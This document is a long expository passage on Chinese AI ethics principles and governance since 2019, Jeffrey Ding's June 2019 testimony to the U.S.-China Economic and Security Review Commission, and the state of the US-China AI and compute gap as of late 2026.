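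Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, gave the simpler answer that researchers should stay away from strong AI, meaning AI with human-like general intelligence. This avoids the problem of controlling such a system, and the proposal carries some weight because Zhou is a leading researcher. But it works only if nearly everyone complies, so it also depends on cooperation between countries. Discussion of the question continued in China, and *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed Chinese opinion on it.

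Ding ended his introduction to Zhao's essay by rejecting "this fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China".

### Privacy from companies and from the state

Ding told Vanian in July 2019 that Chinese consumers were wary of companies that were careless with their data, and worried about having it stolen. He said that another common Western assumption, that Chinese people did not value privacy because they lived under an authoritarian government, confused privacy from the state, which is a civil liberty, with privacy from companies, which is a matter of consumer protection. He also thought that the AI industry could not keep growing unless it got better at protecting data.

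*Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a reading list on AI in China, made the same distinction and recommended issue 47 of ChinAI, from March 2019. That issue covered SenseNets, a facial recognition company in Shenzhen that had left a database open on the internet. The database held the recorded movements of more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang. The case involved both kinds of privacy, because the company had stored the data carelessly and the tracking served the police.

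The distinction explains how China could have a lively debate about privacy and still build a vast surveillance system. It also matches the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, under which companies need people's consent for many uses of their data, and people can withdraw it. Government bodies can collect data without telling people if telling them would interfere with official duties.

### The Beijing AI Principles

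The Beijing AI Principles, the best-known Chinese statement on AI ethics from these years, came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Beijing's science commission and the government of Haidian, a district with many universities and technology companies, set up BAAI in November 2018 to carry out the city's AI plan. The science ministry, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii supported BAAI.

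Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). He also directed BAAI's research centre on AI ethics and governance, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*. Peking University, Tsinghua and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the principles, along with an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. There are fifteen, in three groups:

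| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Do good; for humanity; be responsible; control risks; be ethical; be diverse and inclusive; open and share |
| Use | Use wisely and properly; informed consent; education and training |
| Governance | Optimizing employment; harmony and cooperation; adaptation and moderation; subdivision and implementation; long-term planning |

The principles for research and development are the most conventional. Developers should respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", reduce bias, and make their systems easier to explain and audit. They should also share AI through open platforms, so that no company monopolizes data. Under the principles for use, people should know how an AI system affects their interests and be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens.

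The governance principles are more distinctive. They urge caution about uses of AI that could greatly affect employment, and call for countries to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race". Under "long-term planning", they encourage continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence. This put a concern of Zhao's into a document that China's leading universities endorsed. But the clause is mild. It sets no limit on building such systems and does not require them to pass any test.

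Sources give two dates for the release. The principles' own page gives 25 May 2019, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), dated 26 May, reports that the institutions unveiled them on Saturday, the 25th. TechNode and others give 28 May, which cannot be the date of the first release because Xinhua had already reported it. The English version may have come out on the 28th, but Tai and colleagues date it only to "late May".

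Ding covered the principles in issue 52 and thought well of them. When he criticized BAAI's technical work that November, he exempted its work on ethics and safety and referred readers to his earlier coverage. In January 2020, Ding and colleagues described the principles as arguably China's most important AI ethics document up to that point.

### The expert committee's eight principles

By then another text had a claim to that description. On 17 June 2019 an expert committee that the science ministry had set up issued its own eight principles, which DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translated in full. Zeng was a member of the committee, and both sets of principles call for fairness, safety, international cooperation and an end to data monopolies.

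The committee was more specific about privacy, which it gave its own principle. It wanted limits on how organizations collect, store and use personal information, and better ways for people to give and withdraw permission. It also proposed a system for deciding whether developers, users or others are responsible when something goes wrong.

Other parts were weaker. The committee mentioned human rights but not dignity, freedom or autonomy, and it included "safeguarding societal security" in the same clause. The Chinese government cites security to justify much of its surveillance. The committee did not discuss employment, and it referred only to "increasingly advanced AI" rather than to AGI or superintelligence. It also wanted international cooperation with "full respect" for each country's approach, which would make it easier for governments to reject outside criticism.

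The committee's head, Xue Lan, denied that lax regulation was the reason Chinese AI was advancing quickly. According to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), from the state broadcaster CGTN, he credited China's large economy, which offered many places to apply the technology. He added that the government was paying so much attention to regulation because China was still a developing country with room to improve.

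### Criticism and replies

Some Western observers took the Beijing AI Principles as a guide to official policy. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, expected them to indicate how the Chinese government would regulate AI. In *Import AI 149*, he also pointed out that the US government had not yet set out its own principles, though it had supported those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. MIT Technology Review said the Beijing principles were remarkably similar to Western guidelines and might signal that Beijing was willing to rethink its use of AI. But the State Council had neither written nor endorsed them. According to TechNode, the science ministry had very likely approved the text, but even with that approval it was only a step towards an official position.

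TechNode also made the most detailed sceptical case, arguing that the principles were "feel-good" statements without concrete steps for carrying them out, and were hard to take seriously given how China used AI. The government watched people in public places across the country through its Skynet and Sharp Eyes programmes. In August 2018, state-funded researchers had published a paper on AI models that identify a person's ethnicity. The month the principles came out, Alibaba brought its smart city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial recognition cameras. Alibaba belonged to the industry alliance that endorsed the principles, and Megvii, one of BAAI's supporters, was already working with the police in Xinjiang.

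TechNode offered several replies to its own criticism. Most AI principles had the same faults, wherever they came from. The OECD's, released three days before Beijing's, were ten single sentences, half of them addressed to governments, and TechNode considered the Chinese text more substantial. It thought the Beijing drafters had a good record and probably meant what they wrote. By publishing in English, they had also invited foreigners to discuss AI ethics with them, whereas Baidu and Tencent had mostly presented their ideas on the subject in Chinese.

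These are good reasons to believe the drafters were sincere, but they do not resolve the conflict with state surveillance. The text does not mention the police, and its clause on privacy and freedom is among the principles for research and development. A company could endorse all fifteen principles without anyone asking it to turn down a police contract.

The complaint about vagueness was easier to answer, because the Beijing AI Principles had already called for more detailed guidelines for particular uses under "subdivision and implementation". *Artificial Intelligence for Children* later gave Beijing a separate set of principles.

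### Ding's doubts about BAAI

In the autumn of 2019 BAAI held its first international conference, which drew 1,500 people. The institute planned to fund 300 AI scholars over three years, at about $71,000 a year each, and to open ten joint laboratories with companies. The first two were with Megvii and the online retailer JD.com.

In issue 73 of ChinAI, Ding asked what BAAI was adding and why Megvii and JD.com would not simply work with a university such as Tsinghua. His "cynical take" was that BAAI mainly generated publicity and let officials believe they were doing something impressive in AI. He was more interested in Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which was building a computing cluster and planned to open a larger one to universities and small companies.

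BAAI was more productive than he expected. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model for language and images with 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, but Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for any one input, so the comparison overstates the difference. Building it was still a serious technical project. BAAI later released BGE, a family of text-search models that developers in many countries use.

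Ding's question about what BAAI itself contributed was still fair, because Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, was a professor at Tsinghua. Ding had suggested in passing that BAAI might offer money and "some sort of coordinating power", and Wu Dao fits that description well.

### Rules and safety tests by 2026

By 2025 the Chinese government had broadly done what it promised in the 2017 plan. Its 2023 measures require companies that offer generative AI services to the public to prevent discrimination and protect users' data. These aims overlap with the 2019 principles but also with European and American ideas, so it is hard to tell how much influence the principles had.

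In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. By then 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Ding covered the industry's commitments in issue 344, on 26 January 2026.

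Concern about superintelligence also reached the top of the government. At a conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China was willing to cooperate, so it chose encouraging statements. Zeng was still making the case in February 2026, when he discussed the risks with a *People's Daily* commentator in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

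Much of the practical work fell to CAICT, co-author of the 2017 book. In January 2026 Ding translated the first half of its latest report on AI safety. The report's four authors included people from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models, as Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

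CAICT had been testing Chinese models since April 2024. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Ding had earlier concluded that CAICT's tests were shrinking to little more than checks for made-up facts, but in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) he admitted that he had missed these results.

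The tests were a limited check on companies because CAICT invited companies to register for them and published most results without naming the models. The same issue of ChinAI linked to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, about the rules for the most advanced models. The rules did not require companies to have their systems attacked regularly to find weaknesses, and relied mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time.

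## The June 2019 testimony in Washington

On 7 June 2019, Ding testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American national security. He told the commissioners that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States in AI, and that many people who thought otherwise were using the word "AI" too loosely to compare the two countries.

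He had made a related argument in a November 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner. They argued against zero-sum thinking about AI, the assumption that any gain for China is a loss for the United States.

### The hearing

The day's hearing included an hour and a half on AI and also covered new materials and new energy. The transcript, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), begins with warnings from the two co-chairs. Thea Lee said that American leadership in technology was "not guaranteed" and called China's pursuit of a decisive advantage a significant threat. Robin Cleveland feared that American universities and companies would become "unwitting partners" in military-civil fusion, China's programme to connect commercial production and university research with its armed forces.

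Toner, the second witness, was director of strategy at CSET, a Georgetown research centre that had opened that January. She had spent nine months in Beijing as an affiliate of Ding's group at Oxford. She compared AI to electricity because it has many uses, of which only a small part are military. She argued that broad restrictions on access to AI research would therefore slow American laboratories and drive researchers to other countries. Some 59 per cent of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States came from abroad. She wanted Congress to make immigration easier for them and to spend more on basic research and technical standards.

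The third witness, Elsa Kania of CNAS and CSET, studied the Chinese military. Her written statement had about 300 footnotes. She reported that Chinese strategists expected AI to change the character of war and that each branch of the armed forces had its own projects, from undersea drones to swarms of aircraft. She thought China had the potential to "compete with or even leapfrog" the United States.

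### The AI abstraction problem

Ding blamed much of the talk of a Chinese "AI superpower" on what he called the AI abstraction problem. People used "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms, until the concept became "so slippery that it is no longer analytically coherent or useful". The claim that China leads in AI may then be true of facial recognition but false of software, and no single piece of evidence can settle it.

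His best example was a 2018 white paper in which two members of a House subcommittee on information technology warned that China's fast-growing investment in AI endangered American leadership. The only evidence they cited was China's research spending in all fields combined.

Ding divided the question in three ways. He compared what each country put into AI research and what came out. He then compared the layers of the technology, from the software that everyone builds on to finished products, and finally subfields such as computer vision and language processing. These were his main figures:

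| Division | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | AI patent applications first filed at home, then also abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Outputs | Citations of AI papers, against the world average, 2016 | 15% below | 83% above |
| Inputs | AI practitioners, share of world total | 13% | 26% |
| Inputs | AI experts, share of world total | 2% | 41% |
| Inputs | Companies among the 20 biggest research spenders in software and computer services, 2018 | 3 | 12 |
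| Layers | Open-source AI software mainly developed in the country | 13% | 66% |
| Subfields | Facial recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | under 150 |
| Subfields | Military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned", 2003–2015 | under 100 | over 700 |

### What the figures support

China had published more AI papers than the United States every year since 2006, and since 2014 its patent office had received more first filings in AI than any other. Ding gave both leads less weight because of doubts about quality. One econometric study had found that government subsidies inflated China's patent counts by more than 20 per cent. The citation figures imply that the average American paper received a little over twice as many citations as the average Chinese one (1.83 / 0.85 = 2.15). The 4 per cent figure for filings abroad partly reflects where Chinese companies did business, since a company usually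 patents an invention where it hopes to sell it, and many Chinese AI companies sold mostly at home.

China's standing in AI talent depended heavily on how talent was defined. Ding used "practitioners" for people who can apply existing AI packages to a particular problem, and "experts" for those who can lead research. The count of practitioners came from Tencent's research institute, and in his 2018 index he had entered the same shares under "AI experts". The new expert count came from the Canadian company Element AI. It relied largely on LinkedIn, which few people in China used, so it probably exaggerated the gap. But researchers at Tsinghua University also ranked China lower for leading AI talent (sixth in the world) than for AI talent overall (second).

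Ding's weakest evidence was on spending. The two governments seemed to spend similar amounts. China's industry ministry planned to spend $950 million a year, and the US government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified projects in 2015. He argued that companies spent far more, and that most of the biggest spenders were American. But he counted their entire research budgets, as he acknowledged in a footnote. This was a narrower version of the shortcut he had criticized in the House paper.

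The software figures were more persuasive, partly because they came from a Chinese government white paper. Its contributors, including Baidu, Huawei and Peking University, called open-source AI software "an area that must be fought for". Toner made the same point about TensorFlow and PyTorch, the libraries that Google and Facebook had released for building AI models. They were the most widely used in China too, even though Baidu had a rival library.

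For the subfields, Ding went back to raw patent counts, though he had just explained why they are misleading. The counts probably overstated China's strength in facial recognition and may have understated it in military technology, since armed forces keep much of their work secret.

Together these measures make a good case that the United States was ahead in 2019. They give weaker support to the claim that China was not about to overtake it, because nearly all of them describe a single year or period. The clearest trend in the testimony favoured China, where more than half of all AI companies ever founded had started between 2014 and 2016.

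### Recommendations

Ding believed the United States was ahead, so he advised Congress not to rush. He argued that keeping existing policies was defensible and that industrial policy often backfired. He wanted Congress to get better at judging technology first, for instance by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until lawmakers cut off its funding in 1995.

He also thought the government should put more effort into American research than into blocking Chinese investment. Many promising ideas never get from the laboratory to the market, a gap people in the field call the "valley of death". Asked for details, he suggested a Defense Department loan programme for risky startups and partnerships in which companies, universities and hospitals would share data on brain disorders.

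His last recommendation was to worry less about supremacy over China and more about accidents, unexpected effects and loss of control. He saw this as part of staying ahead, because accidents make people distrust a technology and slow its adoption. The three recommendations depend on his assessment to different degrees. A country that was behind would have less reason to wait but just as much reason to prevent accidents.

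### Questions from the commissioners

James Talent, a former senator, asked whether two of the witnesses, Kania and Ding, were contradicting each other. Kania had described the Chinese military as moving quickly, while Ding had written that American innovation in military AI "laps the rest of the world". Both said they did not necessarily disagree. Kania looked at military research that seldom appears in patents, and Ding wanted numbers he could compare across countries. Ding added that weapons makers often patent the components of secret systems.

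Toner tried to reconcile the two accounts by saying that Ding had studied China's capabilities and Kania its intentions. She said the indicators suggested that China had "not yet had significant success". Kania objected that China already had real results, including hypersonic weapons and machine learning for analysing satellite data. The witnesses therefore disagreed about China's progress, even if they agreed about its aims.

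They also disagreed about Xinjiang. Toner thought people overstated AI's role in the repression there. The authorities relied on checkpoints, phone searches and informants as well as on widely available facial recognition, so limits on AI research would do little to stop them. Kania replied that surveillance technology was central to the repression, and that fear of it kept people silent even where the systems were incomplete.

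Jeffrey Fiedler, a commissioner, asked Toner whether she would bar American investment in the Chinese companies involved. She said at first that she did not know enough to answer. Fiedler complained that everyone could see why a cattle prod should face sanctions, but that people found clever reasons to hesitate when the harm was less direct. Toner then agreed that an investment ban should probably be at the top of the list of responses. Four months later, the United States placed Megvii and SenseTime under Entity List restrictions.

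Michael Wessel was worried that China would steal American data. Ding questioned how long China's own advantage in data would last. He pointed out that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had gathered millions of miles of driving data from simulations, which do not require a large population. He was less convincing on medical records. He said that American researchers had access to Chinese patients' data through joint projects, but agreed when Wessel asked whether they could use it only under the Chinese government's control.

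Another commissioner, Roy Kamphausen, said he wanted to be reassured but wondered whether Ding was engaged in "special pleading" for the United States. He asked what Chinese scholars said. Ding replied that they tended to play down China's strengths, and thanked Kamphausen for asking him to argue against himself. He then gave two ways he could be wrong. First, a change in technology can give latecomers an opening, and a shift from GPUs to chips customized for AI might be such a change. Second, China might put new inventions to use faster than the country that made them.

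More generally, Fiedler was doubtful because the US government had a poor record of estimating how long China takes to achieve things. "We were wrong about how rapidly they could modernize their military," he said.

### The Commission's 2019 report

The press also covered the military questions. Air Force Times (2019) quoted Ding on the hype but presented the hearing as part of a long debate about civilian technology that armies can turn into weapons.

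In its annual report that November, the Commission repeated much of the co-chairs' alarm. It wrote that Chinese work on AI "could undermine US economic leadership and provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", according to TechNode (2019). TechNode's summary also listed weaknesses that Ding had described, including China's inferior chip industry and its shortage of talent compared with the United States. Other analysts had made these points too, so it is hard to say how much the Commission took from him. The Commission remained interested in his work. Its February 2023 biography of him, *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023), describes him as having "previously testified".

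### American and Chinese AI in 2026

By December 2026 China had still not overtaken the United States, but its best models were only months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index of benchmarks, and counted the days between the two releases.

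The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves could be different.

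Other estimates were similar. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. After the release of an earlier Kimi model, K3, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. The gap also varied by ability. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

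The American lead in computing power was much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out from it how much electricity the computers inside could use. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they calculated that the site had as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3 to 12 per cent.

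One pair of sites cannot represent two countries, but the chip makers' output supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of American export controls. The opening in chips that Ding had described to Kamphausen had not allowed China to catch up. Electricity was a Chinese strength, and in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) thought China's huge expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap.

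Ding's forecast has therefore held up better than some of the reasons he gave for it. His view of hardware still looks right. But China came within three months of the best public models, which would have been hard for a country with 2 per cent of the world's experts and little influence over the software that others build on. In open-weight models, China had moved ahead. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, matched the level closed models had reached 177 days earlier, which put it about three months further behind them than Kimi. Downloadable models are different from the software libraries Ding counted in 2019, but developers build on them in much the same way. Toner had told the Commission that openness drew strength to the United States, and by 2026 Chinese companies could make a similar argument.

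### Invention and diffusion

At the hearing, Thea Lee asked how Americans would know when to worry more. Ding answered that breakthroughs in research and in commercial use come at different times. He said the steam engine took about 80 years to show its full effects and electricity perhaps 40 years to spread widely. The slow spread of new technology became central to his later work. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argued that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

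In 2019 Ding told Kamphausen that diffusion might help China do better than he expected, but by 2023 he saw it as a reason to expect less of China. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China's adoption of cloud computing, industrial software and similar technologies lagged "far behind the US", the South China Morning Post reported. A country slow to adopt those technologies would probably be slow to adopt AI as well.

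Some analysts reached the opposite conclusion. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, which favored China because of its entrepreneurs and plentiful data. Ding had cited the book as an example of the hype. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay in The National Interest by a national security specialist who had worked with a technology executive, warned that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade.

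Ding's evidence was more systematic than a list of impressive Chinese applications, but it was indirect. Companies may adopt AI more readily than they adopted cloud computing, especially if it is cheap and they can run it on their own machines. Open-weight models offer both advantages, including to companies outside China. The chief executive of the American software company Kong told Axios in July 2026 that use of these models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading closed models were "too expensive". If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, American companies that run cheap Chinese models add to American strength.
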